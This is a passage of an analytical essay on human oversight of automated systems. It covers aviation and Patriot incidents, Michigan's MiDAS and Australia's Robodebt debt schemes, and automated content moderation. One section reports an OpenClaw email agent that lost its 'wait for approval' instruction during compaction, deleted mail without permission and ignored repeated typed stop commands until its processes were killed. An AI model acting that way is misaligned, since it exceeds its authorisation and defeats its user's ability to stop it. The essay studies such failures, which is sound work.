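Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer has had no such preparation and must act on very little information. A refund clerk who has watched claims all day may realise at once that a courier's data has gone wrong, while a manager called in from a meeting has to start with the first claim.

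Noticing a failure quickly may not be enough to stop it, as the crash of Air France Flight 447 shows. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. In Scharre's account, the pilots correctly identified the loss of their speed readings 11 seconds later, while the aircraft was still flying normally. Although they had the controls and full authority to use them, they kept misreading what the aircraft was doing and made a series of errors that stalled it. The crash killed all 228 people on board. Scharre blames confusing displays and opaque automation in part, but he also calls the first errors inexplicable, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole accident to the autopilot.

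The Patriot operators of 2003 were also at their controls. In the first shooting, the crew had only seconds to judge whether the British jet was an incoming missile, as the battery had classified it. If it had been a missile, hesitating could have killed them. The battery waited for their approval to fire, but the supposed missile still limited their time to decide. Doing nothing would have prevented the mistake, but they had little time to consider it. In the second shooting, the battery was set to fire by itself, so nobody had a separate chance to refuse the shot after an operator gave the command to make it ready. Identifying the target correctly would have helped only before that command.

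### Telling an agent to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, noticed an AI agent's failure and understood it within about a minute, but couldn't stop it. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email, and had told it to suggest what to delete and do nothing until she approved. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and she had come to trust it.

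Her real inbox was much larger. Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced her posts on his blog. In them, she explains that the inbox's size triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to save space. The agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction, so it stopped waiting for her and did not tell her.

A screenshot shows that Yue then asked the agent from her phone at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it not to do that at 6:01, and told it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03. It kept running commands to clear out old mail. She ran to the computer it was working on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent stopped only when she killed all its processes there.

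Almost all of the delay here came from the last two parts, reaching a control that worked and getting the system to obey. A typed message can stop an agent only if the agent reads it and acts on it. Killing the processes works even if the agent ignores its messages, but Yue could do that only at the computer. If she had been on a train, she could have watched the deletions on her phone but would have had no practical way to stop them.

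This is one user's account of one incident, so we can't tell from it how often agents ignore such messages. But it shows why a stop button needs testing while the system is busy. An agent that stops promptly when it is idle, or when the inbox is small, may not do so in the middle of a long task.

Nobody in these cases lost time getting permission, because each person could act without asking anyone. Permission can cause more delay in an office, as in the refund example, where waiting for the manager takes 15 minutes and the shop loses £60,000 in that time at the slower speed. An organisation can remove this part of the delay by deciding in advance who may stop what, but it can do little beforehand to shorten the time a clerk takes to understand a fault nobody has seen before.

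### Stopping and undoing

Stopping a system prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. Whether a late stop is good enough depends on how fully and quickly someone can reverse the effects of those earlier actions, and how much money or effort that takes.

The refund example again gives rough figures, this time for three hypothetical cases. In the first, the shop can cancel each wrong payment for £1 in staff time. In the second, it has to write to customers, which costs £5 a case and brings back 60% of the money, so each wrong refund costs the shop £37, made up of the £5 and the £32 it never recovers. In the third, the shop recovers none of the money.

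| How far the shop can undo the refunds | Loss if it stops after 2,250 | Loss if it never stops and pays all 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully, at £1 each | £2,250 | £6,000 |
| Partly, at a cost | £83,250 | £222,000 |
| Not at all | £180,000 | £480,000 |

If the shop can fully reverse the payments, the clerk's 45 minutes hardly matter. Even if she didn't find the fault until the next morning, the shop would lose £6,000 instead of £480,000. If the shop can reverse them only in part, stopping the software early and reversing payments afterwards both save a good deal of money. If it can't reverse them at all, the loss depends entirely on how soon she stops the software.

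When a system takes a single irreversible action, a person on the loop can prevent the harm only by intervening before the action takes effect. In Tempe, the operator braked too late, after the impact. A late stop is still useful in a long series of irreversible actions, because it spares the later victims.

Yue's emails were probably closer to the first row. The commands in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days. If the agent did nothing more drastic, she had minutes to stop it but weeks to restore the messages. She couldn't safely rely on this while the agent was running, though, because an agent that had already ignored one instruction might also empty the trash. Some designs deliberately allow more time to stop a failure, for example by delaying a deletion.

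Undoing an action also has a deadline, so a technically reversible mistake can become permanent if nobody notices it in time. If the agent had quietly moved a single important message to the trash, Yue might not have noticed until the 30 days were over. Restoring the record may not repair the consequences either, since an invitation recovered from the trash is of little use after the meeting.

Human monitoring is the wrong safeguard against failures that unfold within seconds and can't be undone. Bainbridge reached this conclusion about nuclear reactors. She wrote that manual shutdown is adequate if the process can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If it can't, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. She advised against building the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are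 unacceptable.

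## Benefit and debt decisions issued without a caseworker

A benefits programme in Michigan sent out wrong demands for money and ran for nearly two years, and a similar one in Australia ran for about four. Such demands do their damage over months, so people had plenty of time to notice and stop them. Both programmes compared two sets of income records and treated a mismatch as grounds for a demand. In most cases, they removed the caseworker who used to look into the mismatch first.

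### How Michigan found fraud

People claiming unemployment benefits in Michigan report their weekly earnings to the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, and employers report wages separately. From October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared the two sets of reports and decided whether a claimant had committed fraud. According to the trade magazine Government Technology, it worked without human backup until 7 August 2015, on cases dating back to 2007.

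Former claimants later sued over the system. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a US appeals court set out their account of how it worked:

1. MiDAS found a discrepancy, for example wages in a quarter for which the claimant had reported a week without any.
2. It sent her a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that she no longer used.
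3. If she didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud.
4. She then owed the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.
5. If she didn't pay, the agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

An overpayment of $2,000 could therefore turn into a demand for $10,000. The penalty depended on intent, which a data match can't establish because it shows that two figures differ but not why.

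Northern Express, a local newspaper, describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had earned each week. The weekly figures didn't match, and MiDAS issued a fraud finding against her. She needed a year and a half to overturn it, and learned the details of the claim only at the end. A caseworker with both sets of figures might have spotted the explanation in a few minutes.

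Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project that helped unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators can be good because computers are cheaper and more consistent. But he complained that the search for fraud was catching many more innocent people.

### Findings with and without an investigator

The 93% error rate usually cited for MiDAS comes from a first state review, which covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). The reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of them (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) still gives 93% as the system's error rate.

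But the state went on to review many more cases and published the results in August 2017, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer decided alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer opened the case and referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

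The better figure for fully automated findings is 85%. If the 40,195 cases include all of the first 22,427, the state reversed about 74% of the rest.

A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly detected an overpayment but wrongly found that the claimant intended to commit fraud.

This comparison is rare because the same agency used the same software over the same 22 months, with and without an investigator, and then checked both sets of findings. Findings were wrong about half as often when an investigator took part.

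The investigators' effect could be much greater than that, because the state reviewed only the findings that went ahead, not the suspicions that investigators dropped. Suppose investigators received the same mix as the computer handled alone, with 85 wrong accusations for every 15 right ones, and kept all 15 right ones. If 44% of their findings were wrong, they let about 12 wrong accusations through and stopped the other 73, which is a detection rate of 86% in the filter formula.

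This is far higher than the 39% that programmers achieved with a coding agent's silent defects. Investigators had an advantage because they could ask a claimant what had happened, but the rate is still high enough to suggest that the two groups of cases differed from the start.

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. If people who didn't answer the questionnaire automatically received a finding, the fully automated group would include many who had never seen it, and investigators would have received more of the people who had answered. The automated findings would then look worse even if the investigators had contributed nothing. But if the agency referred the hardest cases to investigators, the comparison understates their contribution.

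The reversals may also make the investigators look more accurate than they were, because an investigator's notes could help a finding survive the review whether or not it was right. And the state doesn't seem to have had a settled definition of the two groups. In May 2017 it counted roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but in August it counted 22,589 and didn't explain the change in its announcement. The gap between 85% and 44% is good evidence that involving people helped, but it doesn't measure how much.

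### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Department of Human Services compared benefit recipients' declared income with tax records for years before automating the process. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, described the old and new procedures in its final report. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog, reproduces much of the report's overview.

Under the old procedure, staff examined about 20,000 files a year, picking those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see if the discrepancy had a simple explanation. If it didn't, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay information. The department could demand money only after these steps.

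The new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, started with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The recipient received a letter with instructions to explain the discrepancy on a website. If she didn't respond, or her answer didn't explain it, the system took the annual income her employer had reported and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received, the system raised a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty. The department could recover the money from her current benefits or her tax refund, or send debt collectors.

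The law based each benefit payment on what the person had actually earned in that fortnight. Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims a benefit. She reports her earnings correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a hypothetical rule, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150.

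| | Each of 13 fortnights with work | Each of 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she could have had on averaged earnings | A$125 | A$125 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$425 |

The system would bill her 13 × A$425, or A$5,525, and the penalty would raise this to about A$6,078, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings in the months when she worked, but the department doesn't give her A$125 for each of those fortnights, so the errors don't cancel out.

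Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with irregular hours. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing in Austaxpolicy, notes that students are particularly exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. More precise dates from the employer would have prevented the error in the example, but employers could report the whole tax year instead. A compliance officer using the old procedure would have asked for the dates.

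The department also handled far more cases, going from about 1,000 people in the last part of a limited release to 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files officers used to examine in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those in the online system. Officers had previously picked the most suspicious files, so the additional cases were probably weaker on average. The error rate might therefore have risen even if officers had checked every case as carefully as before.

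The government accepted in 2019 that it couldn't raise debts from averaged income alone, and announced refunds in May 2020. According to Royal Commission figures cited in AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, it repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

Evidence from the Royal Commission led to a further settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments are due before the end of the year. The budget package that introduced the programme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but SBS News puts the programme's total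 cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### The chance to object before paying

The person accused is in some ways an ideal reviewer, because she knows when she worked and has a strong reason to object to a wrong demand. Both programmes relied on her to do much of what the caseworker had done, and proceeded if she didn't respond. The travel agent that buys a ticket unless its user objects within fifteen minutes works similarly, except that its user has asked for a ticket.

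In the 2015 Australian pilots, only about 40% of recipients responded. At that rate, even if everyone who responded had corrected every mistake, about 60% of the wrong debts would have gone through. The department wrote to the addresses and online accounts it had on record, some of them years out of date. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

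Responding could also backfire. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed their annual income, but nobody warned them that the system would then average that figure and bill them for a debt.

Robodebt also moved the burden of proof onto the recipient. Under the old procedure, an officer had to establish that a debt existed, and could use legal powers to get records from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to show that there was no debt, without any such powers, for periods up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed or were unhelpful.

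Similarly, a Michigan state audit found that the state's unemployment agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), people couldn't appeal in time because the notices were inadequate.

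An appeal can recover all of the money, but the person has to manage without it in the meantime, and a refund cannot undo harm already done. Michigan's claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the Ford School's explainer. SBS News reports that some Robodebt victims went without food and that some died by suicide as a result of the scheme.

An agency can give people a chance to object before it acts without assigning a caseworker to every file. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have ample opportunity to challenge a debt before the department refers it for recovery, and that staff not pursue recovery of a disputed debt unless the law expressly allows it. These measures would protect people who receive and understand the letter, but they would do less for the 60% who never made contact unless the department also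 had to reach them before acting.

### Whether caseworkers would have done the same

Both programmes used a wrong rule, and caseworkers usually apply a wrong rule when told to. On this view, the automation only carried out a bad policy, and restoring caseworkers would have added paperwork and produced the same demands.

Michigan's figures partly support this. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, May 2017) gave interim results for 14,454 cases with staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged a year. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. So out of every 100 findings with staff involvement, the agency reversed about 34 because of the averaging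 rule and 13 for other reasons, including seven because it contacted the claimant and learned something new.

Australia is a second example. In 2015, before the online system existed, the department ran a manual version in which staff still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond.

People at higher levels also allowed the scheme to go ahead. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One official had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal. The other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful.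 The department had paused the online system in January 2017 and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report.

This objection doesn't fit the Australian case, where relying on averaging and removing caseworkers were part of the same decision. Officers had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that it matched her real income. Otherwise, they could ask the employer. The expected savings depended on cutting most of that work, and averaging let the department calculate a debt from data it already had. If the department had kept the old checks, it would have had little need for the rule.

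Caseworkers applying the wrong rule would also have applied it far more slowly, to about 20,000 files a year instead of 20,000 a week.

Finally, someone who applies a rule every day may notice that it is wrong, but noticing is not enough to change it. In February 2017, compliance officer Colleen Taylor emailed the department's secretary to warn her of "a very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department kept using averaging for more than two years.

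## Automated content removal and account suspension

Australia's benefits department wrote to people before billing them, but social media platforms often use software to remove a post or lock an account before the user can appeal. They act first because a threat or a scam does harm while people can see it. Platforms also handle far too much content for people to read. YouTube removed about 894 million comments between July and September 2023, nearly 10 million a day, and software had flagged 99.5% of them, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

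### From upload to appeal

Software can find rule-breaking posts by matching or by scoring. Matching compares a post with digital fingerprints of material that people have already judged, such as known images of child abuse. Scoring uses a classifier, a program trained on past decisions, to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. Matching is reliable but only finds copies, so software needs a classifier to assess new material, even though classifiers make more mistakes.

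The platform then compares the score with a threshold. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes how Facebook did this for its rule against violent threats. Each comment received a score between 0 and 1. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment immediately and warned the writer. A writer who had recently broken the rules also couldn't post for a day.

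The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the panel that reviews some of Meta's moderation, describes how penalties accumulate on Facebook and Instagram. A first strike usually brings only a warning. After further strikes, the user can lose features such as live broadcasting, and Meta disables an account that reaches a set number of strikes. Strikes expire after a year, but Meta can disable an account for one very serious violation.

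The user normally gets a notice and can appeal. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube creators have 30 days to appeal, and a senior reviewer who didn't make the original decision then reviews the video.

A reviewer can therefore be involved before a removal, after it, or not at all. YouTube normally has a person review a video before removing it. The company's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explains that software sends suspicious videos to reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* describes the 5.3 million videos that software flagged in late 2019 as removed "without any human involvement", although a person would normally have checked a flagged video before YouTube took it down.

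### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. The table uses invented numbers to compare three thresholds and a combination of software and reviewers.

| What the platform does | Violations removed | Violations missed | Acceptable posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes everything above 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Removes everything above 0.8 | 700 | 300 | 300 |
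| Removes everything above 0.95 | 400 | 600 | 20 |
| Removes everything above 0.95 and has reviewers decide between 0.5 and 0.95 | 850 | 150 | 218 |

With software alone, the platform can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed violation does as much harm as a wrongful removal, a threshold of 0.8 is the best of the three, narrowly ahead of 0.95. If it does ten times as much harm, 0.5 is the best. A platform might reasonably choose a low threshold for child abuse and a high one for insults.

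In the last row, reviewers receive 2,480 posts, of which 500 break the rules, and correctly judge 90% of both the violating and the acceptable posts. This is better on both counts than removing everything above 0.8. Because about four in five posts in their queue are acceptable, these reviewers also don't have to look for rare mistakes.

If the reviewers leave, the platform must accept either more wrongful removals or more missed violations unless it gets a better classifier. Lowering the threshold for automatic removal to 0.5 raises wrongful removals from 218 to 2,000. Removing only content that scores above 0.95 raises missed violations from 150 to 600.

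### YouTube without most of its reviewers

When the pandemic forced YouTube to send many of its reviewers home in March 2020, it let software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of them would be acceptable. The alternative was to limit removals to what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. YouTube justified its decision as putting the safety of its community first. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

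In the table below, the late 2019 figures are from Android Central. The early 2020 figures are from Tubefilter (2020), which covers online video, and its *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The last row covers a single quarter and is from Google's *Transparency Report* as it stood in March 2025.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reinstated per 1,000 removed |
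|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 23,000 | 22% | 4 |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 7 |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 14 |
| A later quarter | 9.5 million | 482,000 | 72,000 | 15% | 8 |

Removals nearly doubled in the spring of 2020, while reinstatements almost quadrupled. (TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives only 5.6 million removals for the first quarter, which would fit YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.)

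This is about as close as content moderation gets to an experiment on removing human reviewers, but other things changed too. YouTube was enforcing rules on coronavirus misinformation, though these probably explain little of the increase. Google reported removing 200,000 such videos in a letter published by the office of US senator Mike Lee, which is less than 2% of the spring total even if all those removals fell in that quarter. People stuck at home may also have uploaded more videos. Removals had varied considerably before the pandemic as well. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* gives almost 9 million for the same months of 2019, so the year-on-year increase was only about 27%.

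The appeal figures also have problems. YouTube added staff to handle appeals, which could have raised the number it settled within the quarter. It also stopped giving strikes for videos that nobody had reviewed, unless it had very high confidence in the decision. Creators who lost a video without getting a strike had less reason to appeal. In June 2020, Google changed how it counted appeals and revised its reinstatement figures for late 2019, so the first row may not be exactly comparable with the others.

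Greater reliance on software doesn't seem to have reduced how many people saw the videos before YouTube removed them. In late 2019, YouTube removed 64.7% of the offending videos before anyone had watched them. For the spring of 2020, Axios's *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* gives 42%. Axios's percentages add up to only 90, but even if the missing 10% all had no views, the share would be 52%, still lower than before. The broader removals may have included more old videos, which would already have had viewers.

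YouTube brought reviewers back in September 2020. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that people make more nuanced decisions than software about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment (interview reposted on Low's blog, 2020). A much smaller share of appeals succeeded in the later quarter. The reviewers' return could explain that, but so could four years of changes to the software, the rules and the appeals process.

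The episode supports the premise that reviewers catch mistakes, because YouTube expected to lose either accuracy or coverage without them. But it doesn't show that taking reviewers away always leads to more wrongful removals. With a higher threshold for removal, YouTube would have taken down fewer acceptable videos than usual and left more harmful ones online.

### Why successful appeals understate errors

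YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the videos it removed in the spring of 2020. Its error rate may have been higher, because it reviewed only the roughly 3% of removals that owners appealed. Half of those appeals succeeded. If the remaining removals had been wrong equally often, YouTube would have removed more than 5 million acceptable videos, rather than 161,000. The true number was probably far below 5 million, since creators with a good case are more likely to appeal, but we can't tell from the appeals where it fell between those two figures.

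People may not appeal because they missed the notice, abandoned the channel, or think an appeal is pointless. Some content also loses its value quickly, such as a video about that night's football match. In December 2026, the Oversight Board took up the case of an Instagram account that Meta had disabled over a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders and a slur in its name. Meta found the case difficult enough to refer to the Board, but the user had never appealed, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). If the Board finds that Meta was wrong, it will have identified a mistake that did not show up in appeals.

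An appeal can also fail when the user is right, and the failed appeal then counts as confirmation of the original decision. This is more likely if the second check resembles the first. For example, software that misreads a family photo as abuse may misread it again on appeal.

Users also do not appeal when they are allowed to post something harmful. The Oversight Board's 2026 decision concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had published two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta found these threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. It then banned the account permanently. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta for leaving her at risk for so long.

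A platform could get a better estimate by having careful reviewers recheck a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone had complained, and another sample of posts it had left up.

### When the penalty is the whole account

Wrongly closing an account can do more harm than wrongly removing one video, because the owner can lose years of photographs, a business's customers, and the login for other services.

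In August 2022, the New York Times reported the case of a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse wanted pictures before a video consultation. His phone backed up the photographs to Google, whose software flagged them as possible child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him to the authorities. He lost his email, contacts and photographs, and also his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. Without the number, he couldn't receive the security codes he needed to log in to other accounts.

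The police investigated and found that the father had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account. Software had not acted alone, since Google has people check such images before it reports them. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. A reviewer who sees only the image can't know that a nurse asked for it. The father explained the nurse's request in his appeal, but the appeal failed.

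More than 500 Facebook and Instagram users contacted the BBC with similar complaints in 2025, often because Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One, a cancer patient, lost access for 12 days to the support groups he relied on. Another lost an account with over 5,000 followers that she used to sell dresses. A decision on one service could also affect a user's accounts on others. Muffett (2025), in *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules*, reproduces a BBC report about a man in Aberdeen who appealed against an Instagram suspension and then permanently lost Instagram, Facebook and Messenger.

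Users blamed AI for both the bans and the failed appeals, but in at least one case a person seems to have made the same mistake. Instagram banned a former London teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked his case in June and confirmed the violation. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and apologised, then banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions to Meta.

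In June 2025, Meta acknowledged a problem with wrongly suspended Facebook Groups but denied that there was a wider problem. It didn't comment on individual cases, though it often reversed a ban after a journalist asked about it. These reversals suggest that its appeals process had missed some mistakes, although a company may also restore a doubtful account to avoid bad publicity.

The complaints can't show how often Meta was wrong. Over 36,000 people had signed a petition by then, but nobody has checked each signatory's account, and journalists hear mainly from people who feel wronged. Meta also faced a serious problem. It said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. If it had been right about 99% of those, it would still have falsely accused the owners of more than 6,000 accounts.

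Wrongful strikes can also add up to a wrongful ban, and even a low error rate per post can produce several strikes on a busy account. Suppose a classifier gives a wrongful strike for one post in 200. A shop that posts twice a day will collect three or four wrongful strikes a year, while someone who posts once a month will probably collect none.

In 2020, YouTube's policy was to withhold strikes for most videos that its software removed without human review, which kept those removals from adding up against an account in this way. Another way to limit the damage is to lock an account without deleting its contents, so that a successful appeal can restore everything. The Oversight Board suggests that a long but temporary suspension may sometimes be more proportionate than a permanent ban. It also wants platforms to let users explain their appeals in writing, and to prioritize human review in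 borderline cases.

### Fewer automatic removals, then fewer reviewers

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would use its automatic filters mainly for illegal and severe violations, and would wait for someone to report a post before acting on lesser ones. He also promised filters that "require much higher confidence before taking down content", according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. This made Meta's moderation less direct for minor violations, since a person now had to start the process.

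Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* says that Meta made about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States that quarter as in the previous one, while the amount of violating content on its platforms stayed largely the same in most problem areas. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals on Facebook also fell, from 730 million to 366 million, and that removals for hateful content were the lowest since 2018. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. If a platform removes half as many posts and makes half as many mistakes, the share of removals that are wrong stays the same.

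However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* attributes an increase in violent and graphic content on Facebook to the changes the company made to reduce mistakes. This is a real example of the trade-off in the invented table. Meta has since taken further measures to limit the increase.

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI systems built on large language models would take over more of its moderation during the next few years, and that it would rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its moderators. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports Meta's claim that the new systems were better at spotting scams and people impersonating celebrities. Meta promised to deploy them widely only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods.

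According to eMarketer's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*, people will keep a large role in account appeals. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta planned to give AI more power over appeals too, and later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work.

Constantin also reports Meta's strongest defence, a spokesman's claim that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. If so, both wrongful actions and missed violations have fallen, which a change of threshold alone would not achieve. The spokesman added that Meta's older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about, so those bans are not evidence against the new ones. But the figures are Meta's own, and outsiders can't check them without knowing how Meta counts mistakes. A tool could also make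 fewer mistakes overall while making more of the most serious ones, such as accusing innocent people of child abuse.

TikTok has also shifted moderation toward automation. In August 2025 it put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk and said that automated systems already made more than 85% of its removals for rule violations.

### A right to human involvement after the removal

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts and suspend accounts automatically, but they must tell the user why they acted and whether they used automated means. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Micro and small companies are generally exempt from the complaint rules.

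The Act therefore guarantees a person's involvement only after the action has taken effect, and only for users who complain. This suits a service that removes millions of posts, provided that it can restore them. It suits a suspended business less well, because the business loses customers while it waits. A Calgary DJ told CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* that about 130 days after his appeal, he had still heard nothing. (He lives outside the EU, so the Act doesn't protect him.)

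A company could try to comply through nominal review, as with the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. Reviewers also need new information to consider. In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the Act because their appeals systems didn't let users explain themselves or provide evidence. The father in San Francisco could not have mentioned the nurse in an appeal of that kind.

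Constantin describes a couple who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March 2026, alleging fraud. They appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told them they couldn't request another review. If software alone rejected the appeal, as Constantin indicates, that would appear to conflict with the Act. The Act also lets users turn to an independent dispute settlement body, although its decisions don't bind the platform.

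According to the European Commission's figures for the Act's first two years, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Independent bodies reversed the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Complaints therefore often succeed, but both rates cover only contested decisions, so, like YouTube's appeal figures, they don't measure how often moderation decisions are wrong overall.

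Automation rates are harder to compare. Platforms must send the reasons for their decisions to a public database, where they record separately whether software detected the post and whether it made the decision. A platform that uses software to find nearly everything and people to approve each removal would have a very high automation rate for detection and a very low one for decisions. TikTok's 85% covers removals worldwide and was not reported under the Act.

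### The case for acting immediately

Livestreamed attacks are the clearest argument for fast removal. In March 2019, a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, used Facebook to stream his attack on a mosque for 17 minutes. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched live and that none of them reported it. The first report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Over the next day, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies. Its software blocked 1.2 million of these before anyone could see them, a rate that no team of reviewers could have matched.

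But Facebook's software didn't recognise the original broadcast as an attack. It succeeded afterwards, when it could match new uploads against a video that people had already identified. This combination makes good use of people and software, since a person makes one decision and the software applies it to the copies, but the software would apply a mistaken decision just as efficiently.

Automation can also protect human reviewers. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that watching violence and abuse at work had damaged their mental health. Meta's 2026 announcement lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks it wants AI to take over, according to Social Media Today. Harm to reviewers belongs in any comparison with harm to users, though it is easy to overlook because it occurs before a post is removed or approved.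 YouTube says that training its software requires human review, so automation won't eliminate this harm.

Immediate removal may also improve what people post later. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, studied 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. They compared people whose comments scored just above the deletion threshold with those whose comments scored just below it. Comments with such similar scores are nearly alike, so any later difference between the two groups probably comes from the deletion.

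The threshold didn't decide every case, because user reports and other systems could also delete a comment or spare it. The researchers allowed for this with a simple ratio:

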